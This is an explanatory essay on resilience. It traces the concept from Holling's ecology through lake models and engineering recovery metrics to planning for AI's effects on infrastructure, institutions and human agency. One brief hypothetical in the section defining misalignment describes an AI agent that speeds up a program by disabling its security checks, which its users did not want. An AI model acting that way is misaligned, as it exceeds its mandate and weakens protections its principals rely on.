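# Resilience of What, to What and for Whom in AI Planning

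## What the demand says and where it came from

Resilience is how much disturbance a system can take and still keep the functions and structure that matter. Ecologists gave the word this meaning in the 1970s to describe forests and fish populations. Engineers, disaster planners, city governments and people who plan for the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) have since adopted it. Many resilience researchers say that anyone who calls something resilient should specify what is resilient, to what, and for whom.

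Nobody can check the claim that "the country is resilient to AI" until its author specifies resilience of what, to what, and for whom. An engineer at the power company may agree with the claim because the grid would stay up if somebody used AI to attack its control computers. A translator whose clients have all switched to software may find it absurd. They need not disagree about any facts, since the engineer is thinking of the electricity supply and an attack, and the translator of a livelihood and a change in the market. A more specific claim would be that a county's ambulance service will keep to its usual response times through a two-day computer outage caused by an AI-assisted attack, for everyone in the county, including people who don't speak English on the phone. A drill could test this claim, which may well be false.

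A village bus service illustrates the terms on a smaller scale than a country. The protected system (the "of what") is the bus service. Whoever makes the claim has to say what the service includes, perhaps the vehicles and drivers but not the roads, and what it must keep doing, which is getting people to the clinic and home again. The disturbance (the "to what") is the event or pressure that the service must withstand. It can be a sudden shock like a blizzard or a slow change like ten years of rising fuel prices. A service with a spare bus and good snow tyres may get through the blizzard but still close because of fuel bills. The beneficiaries (the "for whom") are the people who still get their ride, and they are not always the people who bear the burden of keeping the service running. If the council saves the route by dropping the stop at the far housing estate, the service survives but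 the estate's residents have a long walk.

### Ecosystems that absorb change

The ecological meaning of resilience goes back to the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), he argued that ecologists had inherited from physics the habit of asking how constant a system stays. That question suits a device built for one task under predictable conditions. Wild populations meet the unexpected all the time, so Holling thought it mattered more whether they persist than how constant they stay.

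So Holling distinguished stability from resilience. Stability is the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and the faster and smoother the return, the more stable the system. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships among the system's parts. Holling drew the difference as a bowl with a slice cut out of one side. If a marble is rolling in the bowl, stability is how quickly it settles at the bottom, and resilience is how hard a push it can take before it rolls out through the gap. The lip of the gap is a threshold beyond which a disturbed system moves to a different state instead of returning.

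A system can have a lot of one property and little of the other. Holling's best-known example is the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks the fir forests of eastern Canada and had broken out six times since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks, predators and parasites keep the budworm very rare, and balsam fir gradually crowds the spruce and birch. When there is plenty of mature fir and several unusually dry years come in a row, its predators and parasites can no longer contain it. The budworm multiplies and kills so much fir that its own population collapses. Spruce and birch then gain ground, young fir grows, and the cycle starts again. The forest is very unstable, but all its species are still there. Holling argued that they persist because of the swings, since without the outbreaks the fir would crowd out its competitors.

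By contrast, the lake trout catch in Lake Michigan held at around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, which made the population look healthy. The catch rose for four years and then collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout were close to extinct. The trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built, though there were very few lampreys at the time. Holling thought the deeper cause was fishing, which had reduced the population's resilience for decades without any obvious sign of trouble, and that something else would have triggered the collapse if the lamprey had not come. That is a strong claim to make about one lake, and Holling admitted that the examples were a biased sample, that few cases had good long records, and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered completely. But the distinction holds even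 if such collapses are rare, because it requires only that some systems look steady while they become easier to tip into collapse, and it is hard to interpret the trout's decline any other way.

Many people still use "resilience" for what Holling called stability. *Resilience for Whom?* (Cretney, 2014), a review of how geographers and others use the word, describes a popular meaning of "bouncing back" to normal, which Holling came to call engineering resilience. Agencies often say they use Holling's ecological meaning but act on the popular one. The choice matters because someone who wants a quick return will time the recovery, while Holling's meaning leads people to ask how large a shock would make recovery impossible.

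### Why "of what" and "to what"

One of Holling's examples shows why it is not enough to call a system resilient without saying to what. A small crater lake in Italy kept the same low level of biological productivity for many centuries while the land around it turned from steppe to grassland and then to forest. About 171 BC the Romans built a road, the Via Cassia, which slightly altered the flow of water, and the whole life of the lake changed. The lake was resilient to a complete change in the surrounding vegetation but not to a slight change in its water flow. Holling told the story to show that resilience has limits, but it also shows that a system has no single amount of resilience that holds for every disturbance.

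For nearly thirty years this did little harm, because most researchers used resilience as a metaphor or as a property of models. Then people who managed land and water began asking how to measure it, and whether it was rising or falling in the places they managed. Steve Carpenter, a lake scientist at the University of Wisconsin, took up the problem with Brian Walker, Marty Anderies and Nick Abel of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The first two parts of the demand come from the subtitle of their 2001 paper, *From Metaphor to Measurement*, which was "Resilience of What to What?" They argued that anyone assessing resilience must specify which configuration of the system and which disturbances they are interested in.

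"Configuration" is a more precise term than "system". A lake can settle into a clear condition or a murky one, and either can be hard to change, so a manager who reports on "the resilience of the lake" has not said whether the resilient condition is a good one. *Resilience Management in Social-ecological Systems* (Walker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) defines a configuration as a collection of states that meet some set of criteria people care about. A farming district passes through thousands of different states in a decade, with good years and bad, and may meet the criteria in all of them.

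The call for precision predates the 2001 paper. In 1992, Grimm and colleagues published a checklist for anyone discussing the stability of an ecological system. Walker and colleagues complained of loose terminology and multiple definitions in the study of system dynamics, and they endorsed that checklist. The 2001 paper added a version short enough to remember and tried to apply it to two real cases, North American lakes and Australian sheep country.

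### Why "for whom"

A claim about resilience can be tested once it names the system and the disturbance. It can still be true and leave out most of what people want to know, because somebody chose that system and disturbance, and the choice may suit some people better than others. By 2002 the group around Carpenter and Walker was moving towards the question of whom resilience is for. They wrote that the people in a region want different things, that no single measure captures all their values, and that they should take part in the analysis from the start. Louis Lebel, who worked at Chiang Mai University in Thailand, was one of the co-authors.

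Four years later, Lebel, Anderies and colleagues (2006) made this point a separate question in *Governance and the Capacity to Manage Resilience in Regional Social-Ecological Systems*. After asking "the resilience of what, to what?", they wrote, "We must also ask: for whom?" They added the question because a region supplies many goods at once, such as timber, fish, clean water and scenery, and its users differ in their interests, technology and power.

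Their cases show why this is needed. In 2004, the Great Barrier Reef's park authority raised the share of the park closed to all fishing from under 5 percent to 33 percent to protect the reef's resilience. Tourism firms, scientists and conservation groups backed the plan. Many local fishers opposed it, and the federal government compensated commercial fishers who lost income. In Malinau, a forest district in Indonesian Borneo, logging brought in large revenues, but local people saw very little of the money and lived with dirtier water and smaller catches of fish. A planner who wanted to make "the district economy" resilient there would have to say whether that meant the logging revenue or the fishing.

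Lebel and colleagues called their findings about governance tentative because they had assembled the cases after the fact and nobody had designed the studies to test such ideas. That weakness doesn't undermine the third question, "for whom", because a single place where the same measure protects some people and harms others is enough to show that the first two answers are incomplete.

Lebel and colleagues were probably also the first to put the three questions together, though this is hard to prove. In *Urban resilience for whom, what, when, where, and why?*, Meerow and Newell (2016) credited the questions to the 2001 and 2006 papers and a 2014 article by Vale. For the three-part wording, they cited a 2014 work by Thomas Elmqvist, a Stockholm ecologist, but Lebel and colleagues had published nearly the same words in 2006.

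Geographers then asked the third question more critically. By 2014 governments, aid agencies and banks were all promoting resilience, and Cretney collected the objections. Some critics held that an analysis which leaves out power treats everyone as equally able to cope, although a poor country, for instance, may lack the necessary institutions and money. Others objected to how the word can be used politically. A government that wants to cut services, for example, can tell communities to become resilient, meaning that they should look after themselves. For these critics, "for whom" meant asking who gains from the talk of resilience. Cretney also found activist groups using the word for different ends, so the criticism applies more to particular uses of the idea than to the idea itself.

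### Bad things can be resilient

All this matters more because resilience is not always welcome. Carpenter and colleagues gave the examples of polluted water supplies and dictatorships, which can lower people's welfare and be very hard to change. A regime that has outlasted protests, sanctions and a famine is resilient in Holling's sense, since it has absorbed a lot of disturbance and kept its structure. Elmqvist added corruption as another example in *Taking “resilience” out of the realm of metaphor*, an online roundtable on cities by Bolter, Busatto and colleagues.

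Sustainability is a goal and involves a judgement about which conditions are worth having, whereas resilience involves no such judgement, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Good management therefore sometimes means making a system less resilient, as when a town tries to shift a polluted lake out of its murky state. Lebel and colleagues accordingly defined "managing resilience" to include eroding it.

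Whether a system is in a bad state may depend on whom one asks. In the Gulf of Maine, cod and other bottom-dwelling fish collapsed and lobster became extraordinarily abundant. Lebel and colleagues described the result as highly resilient but undesirable for many of the people involved, with fishing towns now dependent on lobster for almost everything. A lobster fisher who does not remember the cod fishery could reasonably disagree that the result is undesirable.

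The word "resilience" lost its neutral meaning as it spread. Lindseth, in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, traces it from Holling's article into the protection of critical infrastructure and preparation for public health emergencies. A key step was *Brittle Power*, a book on the weakness of energy systems in which Amory and L. Hunter Lovins called for a "design science of resilience" and acknowledged Holling's influence. People in these fields assume that critical systems ought to be resilient. This is a fair assumption about a power grid, because hardly anyone wants the grid to fail, but it needs an argument when applied to an institution or a labour market.

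### A parallel from security studies

Scholars of international politics had reached a similar demand from a different starting point. Building on a 1952 essay by Arnold Wolfers, Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, defined security as "a low probability of damage to acquired values" and held that the definition must specify whom the security is for and which values it protects. Comparing policies requires five further questions: how much security, from what threats, by what means, at what cost and over what period. Baldwin thus started with the beneficiaries, whom the ecologists reached last. He also warned that a very broad answer is hardly better than none, since security against threats to everything a state values is almost the same as national welfare.

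### What "to AI" can mean

"Resilient to AI" has exactly that breadth. At least three different troubles hide in it, and they have different causes.

Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm. For example, a scammer might use AI to copy a young man's voice, then phone his grandmother and beg for bail money.

Displacement is the loss of work, income or bargaining power because AI does what people were paid to do. For example, an insurance company might lay off most of its claims clerks because software can settle the claims. This can happen even when nobody means any harm and the software works perfectly.

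Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a well-meaning company might ask an AI agent (a system that carries out computer tasks independently) to speed up a slow program, and the agent might do so by switching off the program's security checks, which the company did not want.

AI preparedness means measures taken in society to limit harm from advanced AI. It doesn't include changes to the AI model itself, such as training it to refuse requests for help with fraud. For example, a bank can hold large transfers for a day so that a grandmother who gets a call from a swindler posing as her grandson has time to ring her grandson back. This works whichever model the swindler used. The delay doesn't help claims clerks, who might need wage insurance or retraining, and it doesn't reveal that a program lacks security checks,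 which the company would have to catch by testing the program before using it.

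## How naming the system and the disturbance makes resilience measurable

Once a claim names a system and a disturbance, a researcher can try to measure how large a disturbance the system can withstand before it stops doing its job. Carpenter and colleagues did this in 2001 for lakes in farming country. Ecologists already had a good mathematical model of such lakes, so the team could calculate a number, though measuring it in a real lake is much harder.

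### Why a lake can be clear or turbid

The lakes lie among farms in the Great Lakes region of North America. Farmers bring in phosphorus, a plant nutrient, as fertiliser and animal feed, and most of the excess builds up in the soil. Rain and melting snow wash some of it into the lakes, where it feeds algae. Lakes with little phosphorus have clear water, while lakes with a lot are turbid, or murky, and tend to have green scum, dead fish and water that is expensive to treat.

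Turbid lakes are hard to clean because of the phosphorus in the mud on the bottom. When the water holds little phosphorus, the bottom water has oxygen all summer, and iron compounds in the mud bind the phosphorus there. When algae are abundant, dead algae sink and rot, which uses up the oxygen. The iron compounds then break down and release their phosphorus, which feeds more algae. At Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, a new treatment plant cut the phosphorus entering the lake from outside by 80 percent in 1973. According to a case summary from the Resilience Alliance, a research network, the lake had not recovered by 1981 because the mud kept releasing phosphorus.

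This recycling can give a lake two stable states with a threshold between them. A clear lake recovers if a storm raises its phosphorus to just below the threshold, but if the storm raises it to just above, recycling pushes it higher still and the lake turns turbid and stays that way. Carpenter and colleagues therefore defined the resilience of the clear state as its distance from the threshold, measured in phosphorus in the water. The "of what" is the clear state and the "to what" is a short burst of phosphorus, for example from a storm or a building site. The resilience of the turbid state is how far a clean-up would have to lower the phosphorus to get it below the threshold.

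### The lake in one equation

The model comes from Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*. ("Eutrophication" is the process of a lake filling with nutrients and algae.) Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, rescaled it so that only two constants remain:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

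Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water and its algae, and dx/dt is how fast that amount is changing. The first term, a, is the inflow from the land. The second, bx, is the phosphorus lost, in proportion to x, as it flows downstream or settles to the bottom. The last term, recycling from the mud, is close to zero when x is small, climbs steeply as x rises, and levels off towards 1 because the mud can release phosphorus only at a limited rate. The unit of x is the level at which recycling runs at half its maximum rate, so the figures below are not in milligrams per litre.

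The lake is at rest when its gains equal its losses. Suppose b is 0.52 and the inflow is 0.05. If a storm pushes x up to 0.5, the lake gains 0.05 from the land and 0.20 from recycling, which makes 0.25, and it loses 0.26. Phosphorus falls and the lake slowly clears. If the storm pushes x to 0.6 instead, the lake gains about 0.315 and loses 0.312, so phosphorus keeps climbing long after the storm is over. The threshold is in between, at 0.579. Solving the equation for three different inflows gives these resting points:

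| Inflow (a) | Clear state | Threshold | Turbid state | Resilience of the clear state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.126 | 0.579 | 1.314 | 0.45 |
| 0.07 | 0.236 | 0.401 | 1.420 | 0.16 |
| 0.08 | none | none | 1.467 | none |

At the lowest inflow, a storm that adds 0.2 takes the lake from 0.126 to 0.326, well short of the threshold, so it does no lasting harm. At an inflow of 0.07, the same storm takes the lake from 0.236 to 0.436, past the threshold, and the lake turns turbid. At an inflow of 0.08, the clear state no longer exists, and the lake drifts to the turbid state even without a storm.

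Recycling causes all of this. *Network resilience* (2020), a review of such models, notes that without the recycling term the lake has a single resting point, at a/b. At an inflow of 0.08 that would be about 0.15, roughly a tenth of the level in the table, and no storm could tip the lake into another state.

The clear state vanishes when the inflow passes about 0.0735, but a lake that has turned turbid doesn't clear again until the inflow falls below about 0.02. How hard the change is to reverse depends on b, the rate of loss. Mäler and colleagues showed that if b is 0.5 or less, a turbid lake can stay turbid even if the inflow stops completely, and if b is above about 0.65, there is only ever one state and the lake gets cloudier or clearer smoothly. They added that estimates of the constants vary considerably from lake to lake, so a given lake may not behave like the one in the table.

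### How clear water can hide lost resilience

The equation treats the inflow as a constant, but in a farming district it rises slowly. If farmers keep adding more phosphorus than their harvests remove, phosphorus builds up in the soil and each storm carries more of it into the lake. The phosphorus in the soil is a slow variable, as is the phosphorus in the mud. Slow variables are gradually changing conditions that set how much disturbance a system can take. The phosphorus in the water is a fast variable, since it can jump overnight. Carpenter and colleagues borrowed the phrase "parameters that aren't" for slow variables that modellers hold constant for convenience.

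Soil rich in phosphorus makes large bursts of phosphorus into a clear lake more likely. It also brings the lake's threshold closer, so the lake can absorb less.

Suppose the inflow in the example rises from 0.05 to 0.07 over twenty years. Swimmers still find clear water, with about a sixth of the phosphorus it would have in the turbid state, but the clear state has lost almost two thirds of its resilience. Most people would use water quality as the performance measure, the quantity tracked to tell whether the protected system still does its job. It is a good performance measure, but it doesn't measure resilience. The trout catches in Lake Michigan misled people in much the same way.

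The loss is partly visible. Phosphorus in the clear state has nearly doubled, which careful monitoring would detect, though that reading alone wouldn't be enough to locate the threshold. The lake also recovers more slowly. By the equation, a small disturbance takes nearly three times as long to die away at an inflow of 0.07 as at 0.05.

Management that looks sensible can bring a lake very close to flipping. Mäler and colleagues weighed the value of farming against the damage from phosphorus in a lake with b at 0.6, and found that the best inflow was 0.1. The lake flips at 0.1021, so a manager who hit the target exactly would have a margin of about 2 percent, which is too small for any real programme of fertiliser rules to keep to. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock had already found that allowing for random weather, delays in carrying out policy or uncertainty about the lake usually lowers the best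 inflow, so targets should be stricter than those from a model that leaves these out.

### How the disturbance changes the measure

Distance to the threshold suits a single large shock, such as a once-in-a-century flood. *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues, 2018) sets out which measures suit other disturbances. For a gradual change, the measure is how much further the slow variable can move before the desired state vanishes. In the example lake, that margin shrinks from 0.0235 to 0.0035 as the inflow rises from 0.05 to 0.07. The clear state has therefore lost about 85 percent of its resilience to a further slow rise in inflow, compared with about 64 percent of its resilience to a sudden storm. Both figures are correct, but reporting either one as the loss in "the lake's resilience" would mislead readers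 concerned with the other disturbance.

Repeated shocks need another measure. Meyer and colleagues modelled a fish stock that settles at 100,000 tonnes if left alone and dies out if it falls below 20,000. From its settled level, it can survive a single loss of up to 80,000 tonnes, but repeated smaller losses can still destroy it. If boats take 12,000 tonnes every three months, the stock settles into a pattern between about 73,000 and 85,000. If they take 40,000 tonnes every ten months, it collapses, even though the yearly catch is the same. Even with the smaller, more frequent catches, one extra loss of 35,000 tonnes wipes out the stock if fishing continues, because it no longer has time to recover between catches. Anyone who answers "to what" with "storms" or "cyberattacks" therefore also has to say how big they are and how often they come.

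The same storm pushes some lakes further from their usual state than others. Carpenter and colleagues defined resistance as the amount of outside force needed to displace a system by a given amount. Resilience is how far the system can be from its usual state and still come back.

A small, clear lake might have a resilience of 0.45, with each tonne of phosphorus that washes in raising its phosphorus level by 0.3. A big, clear lake might have a resilience of only 0.16, but a tonne raises its level by just 0.04 because it has more water to dilute the phosphorus. The small lake tips into a murky state after 1.5 tonnes, and the big lake after four, so the big lake will probably stay clear for longer despite having less resilience. People who plan for disturbances usually care about how many tonnes a lake can take, so they need to know both its resilience and how much each tonne raises its phosphorus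 level. Similarly, a bank with a strong firewall and no backups is hard to disrupt but can't absorb much disruption.

### Wool or goats

The second case in the 2001 paper is sheep country in western New South Wales, a dry region of grass and shrubs. Fire limits the shrubs because grass regrows from its roots after a fire, while many woody plants don't recover. Heavy grazing weakens the long-lived grasses that carry fire, so fires become rarer, shrubs spread, and the grass declines further. Above a certain density of shrubs, there is too little grass to carry a fire even if the farmer removes all the sheep, and the land stays shrubby until the shrubs start to die. Shrub cover is the slow variable because it changes over decades, while the leaves that sheep eat come and go within a year.

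Carpenter and colleagues set the two cases side by side, roughly as follows:

| | Lake district | Rangeland |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience of what | Clear-water state | State with both grass and shrubs |
| Resilience to what | Short-term rise in phosphorus inflow, from weather or human activity | Short-term change in climate, grazing or fire |
| Measure in a model | Distance from the stable state to the threshold, in phosphorus per volume of water | Distance from the stable state to the threshold, in grass roots per area of land |
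| Physical measure in the field | Phosphorus in soil, or livestock per area | "Shrub:wood ratio" (probably a misprint for shrubs to grass) |
| What a high value means | Bigger shocks and less resilience | Less resilience |
| Social or economic measure in the field | Whether market prices include the cost of phosphorus pollution | Whether leaseholders can earn money from clearing shrubs, for example by making charcoal; or whether they give future income enough weight |
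| Why it matters | It gives farmers a reason to stop soil phosphorus rising | It gives leaseholders a reason to keep shrubs down |

The model and field rows differ because researchers can rarely measure the distance to a threshold in the field. Carpenter and colleagues said that fitting the lake model to a real lake takes extraordinary data. But farm agencies routinely test soil for phosphorus, and more phosphorus is associated with less resilience. Soil tests can therefore show whether resilience is rising or falling, but not how much is left.

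The social row reflects the law as well as the market. Leaseholders in the region had only the right to graze animals. They needed a licence to grow crops or use timber, and charcoal makers also had to pay royalties. These limits hardly mattered while wool prices were high, but when prices fell, they left farmers with few other ways to make a living from the same land.

The same rangeland can truthfully be called resilient or not, depending on which system one names. Wool production did badly. Shrubs cut the supply of grass, wool prices fell during the 1990s while costs rose, and many farmers left. Carpenter and colleagues thought that the worst-affected land would not go back to producing mainly wool unless demand recovered unexpectedly and stayed high. But over the same decade, goats went from having almost no value to being worth more than sheep. Many properties switched to goats, which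 helped to control the shrubs by eating them. Carpenter and colleagues judged that pastoralism, meaning a living from grazing animals of any kind, was likely to be resilient.

The verdict on goats was a cautious forecast. Goats are picky, so shrubs they dislike could take over, and the measure would then be the share of shrubs that goats won't eat. The verdict on wool also has exceptions. Where shrubs compete only weakly with grass, it can be better to tolerate them and produce somewhat less wool, because burning them off means keeping sheep off the land until enough grass has grown to carry a fire.

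The case also shows that almost any failure can pass for resilience if someone widens the definition of the system afterwards, from wool to livestock, then to farming, then to "the regional economy". Each step may be reasonable, and sometimes the wider system is the one people care about. But a resilience claim can be tested only if its author names the system before the disturbance arrives.

### How engineers measure recovery

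Engineers usually skip the threshold and measure what happens to performance during and after a particular event. Hosseini, Barker and Ramirez-Marquez (2015), in *A review of definitions and measures of system resilience*, describe two influential formulas. The older one is from Bruneau and colleagues (2003), who were concerned with earthquakes. It adds up the performance a community loses between the earthquake, at time t₀, and full recovery, at time t₁:

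Loss of resilience = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

Q(t) is the quality of the community's infrastructure at time t, as a percentage. Suppose a town's water supply drops from 100 to 60 percent and recovers steadily over ten days. The average shortfall is 20 points, so the loss is 200 percentage-point days. A smaller loss means more resilience.

A supply that drops only to 80 percent but takes twenty days to recover also loses 200. The two losses are not equal for a dialysis clinic that can manage on 80 percent but has to close at 60, and neither total shows who lost water. Hosseini and colleagues list other weaknesses in the formula, which assumes that everything worked perfectly before the earthquake, that the damage is instant, and that repairs start at once. Its great advantage is that it works for anything whose performance people can express as a percentage.

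The other formula comes from Henry and Ramirez-Marquez's *Generic metrics and quantitative approaches for system resilience* (2012). It divides recovery by loss:

R(t | e) = [φ(t | e) − φ(d | e)] / [φ(0) − φ(d | e)]

The chosen performance measure is φ. Its level is φ(0) before the event e, φ(d | e) once the damage is done, and φ(t | e) at a later time t. If a bus network normally carries 100,000 passengers a day, falls to 60,000 after a flood and is back to 90,000 a month later, it has recovered 30,000 of the 40,000 it lost, so its resilience at one month is 75 percent. Using the formula requires naming both a performance measure, which is the "of what", and an event, which is the "to what".

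A resilience score depends on which of a system's functions is measured. *A Generic Quantitative Approach to Resilience* (Henry and Ramirez-Marquez, 2010) tells analysts to define the system first and then decide which of its functions to track. One of its examples is Cantor Fitzgerald, a bond-trading firm with offices near the top of the World Trade Center. The attack of September 11, 2001 killed every employee who was at work there. The firm had copies of its computer systems in New Jersey and London, and in less than two months it was handling its usual volume of bond trades and 80 percent of its usual stock trades. Its trading later recovered completely, and the paper scores the firm's resilience at 100 percent. That score is correct for trading volume but does not account for the employees who died.

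The formula can also give odd results. A system that falls from 100 to 80 and recovers to 90 scores 50 percent, while one that falls from 100 to 60 and recovers to 90 scores 75 percent, even though it suffered more damage and ended up in the same place. A system that loses nothing has no score, because the formula would divide by zero. Henry and Ramirez-Marquez accepted this, and said that such a system shows robustness or reliability rather than resilience. A sensible report would give the depth of the fall and the recovery time alongside the score.

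Both formulas measure return to normal, which is closer to Holling's stability than to his resilience. Suppose a small storm adds 0.1 to the example lake. The lake eventually recovers fully at an inflow of either 0.05 or 0.07, so the recovery ratio reaches 100 percent in both cases, even though the lake is much closer to its threshold at 0.07. The Bruneau sum would distinguish the cases a little better, because the lake takes longer to clear at the higher inflow. A good record of recovering from past shocks is still weak evidence that a system would recover from a larger one.

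### What has to carry over to societies

The engineering formulas need only a recorded performance measure, a normal level to compare it with, and an event that starts at a definite time. An ambulance service hit by a computer outage has all of these. When a trade such as translation slowly loses work to software, the loss has no clear starting time, and it is debatable whether the old level of employment is the right one to compare with. A recovery score for translators would therefore depend heavily on the start date and comparison level chosen by whoever calculates it.

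Measuring distance to a threshold requires much more. The system must have at least two stable states, and something must hold it in each, as recycling does in a turbid lake. Bank runs are a plausible social example. Depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money, which makes failure more likely and frightens other depositors. Many other social changes may have too little feedback of this kind, or none. Like the lake with rapid losses, they would get steadily worse under more pressure, with no threshold to measure. A country is also made up of towns and firms that could tip at different times, so a national figure might decline gradually even if many of them collapse suddenly.

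Suppose an insurance office now uses software to settle nearly all its claims. Its figures may be the best it has ever had while the clerks who could settle claims by hand gradually retire. The number of remaining clerks is a slow variable, and nobody will notice it until the software fails. If the office could then hire and train new clerks in a few months, it has one state and a slow recovery. If nobody is left to train them, and customers leave faster than the office can rebuild, it may have a real threshold. Someone would have to study the office to find out which is true, but counting the clerks is useful in both cases.

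Even where a threshold exists, people rarely know where it is before they cross it. Researchers needed several decades to establish what phosphorus does to lakes, which are simpler than labour markets and available in the thousands for comparison. Contamin and Ellison (2009) tested six possible warning signs on simulated data from a lake model, and rapid fluctuations in the data gave the best notice of a coming shift, even with incomplete information about the causes. Whether a warning comes in time depends partly on how quickly the system responds once managers act. The study also used a model in which a shift was known to be possible, and a ministry watching employment figures wouldn't know that about its labour market.

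Social systems also change while people are measuring them. Carpenter and colleagues counted the abilities to reorganise and to learn as parts of resilience, alongside the distance to a threshold. They had only rough indicators of those abilities, such as whether institutions can run safe experiments and whether people have networks for solving problems together. The abilities probably matter more in a society than in a lake. Farmers who switch to goats have changed what the system does, and a measure based on the roots of grasses would not have shown that change. Carpenter and colleagues warned that indicators can become useless as ecosystems and social expectations shift, and advised setting aside part of any monitoring budget to look for new ones.

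Brand and Jax, in an essay reprinted in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, were more wary of extending the concept from ecosystems to societies. They thought ecologists could measure resilience, but the word had become vaguer as other disciplines adopted it. The vagueness helped people from different fields talk to one another, though Brand and Jax feared it could also hide conflicts between them.

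## The protected system in AI planning

People use "AI resilience" to mean three different things. Some mean that AI systems should keep working. Noam uses the phrase this way in *Into the next generation of digital protection*, and complains that critics focus on the harm AI may do and give little attention to the harm that power cuts, floods, faulty updates and hackers may do to AI. Others mean using AI to make something else resilient, as when a hospital's security staff use a model to find and patch holes in the hospital's software. A third group means that society should withstand the effects of AI.

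These aims can conflict. A chatbot that never goes down is resilient in Noam's sense, but if swindlers use it to write their messages, that reliability harms their victims. Yet a single programme may pursue all three aims. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes the OpenAI Foundation's grant-making, where "AI resilience" covers the behaviour of the models themselves, AI tools for people who defend computer systems, and society's protection against engineered pandemics. A funder can sensibly pay for all of these, but if it announced that AI resilience had improved, readers would not know which of them it meant.

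In AI preparedness, resilience means society's ability to withstand AI. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay that compares the task to adapting to a changing climate, places most resilience measures outside the model. Plans that use this meaning have the greatest need to name the specific system they protect, because "society" is far too large to test.

### What makes it the same system afterwards

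In *An Exploratory Framework for the Empirical Measurement of Resilience* (2005), Cumming, Barnes and colleagues characterised a system by its identity and defined resilience as its ability to keep that identity through internal change and outside shocks. Identity depends mainly on the system's parts, the relationships between them, and the ability of both to last through time. They added innovation because a system that cannot adjust seldom lasts, though they noted that innovation can also destabilise the system.

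The simplest example is a ranch. It stops being a ranch if it loses its ranchers, its livestock, or the ranchers' reliance on the livestock for their living. Replacing the sheep with goats may leave its identity intact. An observer who had written down this definition in advance could call the Australian switch from wool to goats a success without changing the definition afterwards.

Cumming and colleagues also worked through a harder case, the forest region where Bolivia, Brazil and Peru meet and where a highway to the Pacific was to be paved. They proposed thresholds that would mark a loss of identity, including clearing about a quarter of the forest, a 50 percent fall in the rubber or Brazil nut harvest from its 1990 level, and a reserve losing a tenth of its people to migration within five years. They admitted that such choices are subjective and wanted a region's residents to make them.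 They had not yet tested the method rigorously.

The lines can be drawn even where a system has no tipping point of the kind a lake has. For example, nothing changes abruptly when a nut harvest has fallen by 50 percent instead of 49. This is an advantage for social systems, because planners can draw a line without knowing whether two stable states exist. But because planners choose where to draw it, critics can fairly ask who made that choice.

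Planners must also decide whether they are protecting an organisation or a function. Cumming and colleagues allow either, and advise anyone who cares about a function, such as water supply, to choose the parts and relationships relevant to it. If a town closes its library and the school starts lending books to everybody, the organisation is gone but residents can still borrow books. In AI planning the function is usually the better choice, because an organisation can survive by dropping its hardest duties. Courts are a partial exception, because part of what people want from a court is a decision by a publicly accountable judge. A private firm would not provide that, even if it settled disputes quickly and well.

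### Whether AI is part of the system

The identity approach appealed to Cumming and colleagues partly because it separates a system from the forces acting on it. In the lake example, phosphorus is such a force and not part of the lake's identity. AI was easy to treat the same way when outsiders used it against a bank or sold it to the bank's competitors, but this is harder once the bank itself runs on AI. Noam describes AI as a control layer above networks, cloud platforms and applications, so that an attacker can bring down a network by compromising only the AI that runs it.

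Suppose a bank uses an AI model to flag payments that look fraudulent. If its planners treat the model as outside the system they are protecting, an outage is a disturbance, and they ask how the bank would screen payments without the model. If they include the model in that system, they may spend the whole budget on keeping it running and never ask that question. The goal has then changed from a society that can withstand AI to an AI that keeps working.

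It is probably most useful to define a bank that relies on an AI model by what it does for customers, and to treat the model as a replaceable part. The model's outages and errors then count as disturbances even though they start inside the bank. Planners can test whether the model is replaceable by switching it off for a day. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, recommend rehearsals of this kind, including practice with a tool that still runs but gives worse answers. If the bank can't function with the model off, it should state that its resilience depends on the model's supplier staying in business.

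### Three candidates for protection

When planners do name what they want to protect from AI, they usually name infrastructure, institutions or human agency. Human agency covers at least three separate things, so the examples below take up five rows.

| Protected system | Function | Performance measure | Likely slow variable | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments (infrastructure) | Shoppers can pay | Share of payments that go through | Number of independent suppliers | One fault stops several banks |
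| Benefit appeals (institution) | Fair and timely decisions | Waiting time, and share of decisions overturned | Experienced staff hours per case | The agency copes by hearing people less |
| A doctor's skill (agency) | Finding growths without AI | Detection rate with the AI off | Amount of unaided practice | The rate falls on days without AI |
| Influence over one's own decisions (agency) | Choices that fit the person's values | Share of AI-guided choices the person later regrets | Habit of asking AI before thinking | People disown messages they sent |
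| Collective control (agency) | The public can change what governments and firms do | How often public opposition changes a policy | The state's need for people's work and taxes | Elections continue but change little |

### Infrastructure

Infrastructure is the easiest of these to measure, because people notice within minutes when they can't pay. The number of independent suppliers is harder to see. Each bank may reasonably pick the best and cheapest AI vendor, and payments may become more reliable every year, while more banks come to depend on the same few firms.

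Noam gives several examples of failures at shared suppliers. In 2017 one employee's mistake took down an Amazon storage service for about three hours, along with companies that relied on it, such as the payment firm Venmo. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights over five days and had to reset over 40,000 servers by hand, while its competitors suffered less. Noam's examples date from 2015 to 2024, and most are ordinary software or power failures that didn't involve AI. They are good evidence that a fault at a shared supplier spreads widely, but they apply to AI only to the extent that AI suppliers are shared in the same way.

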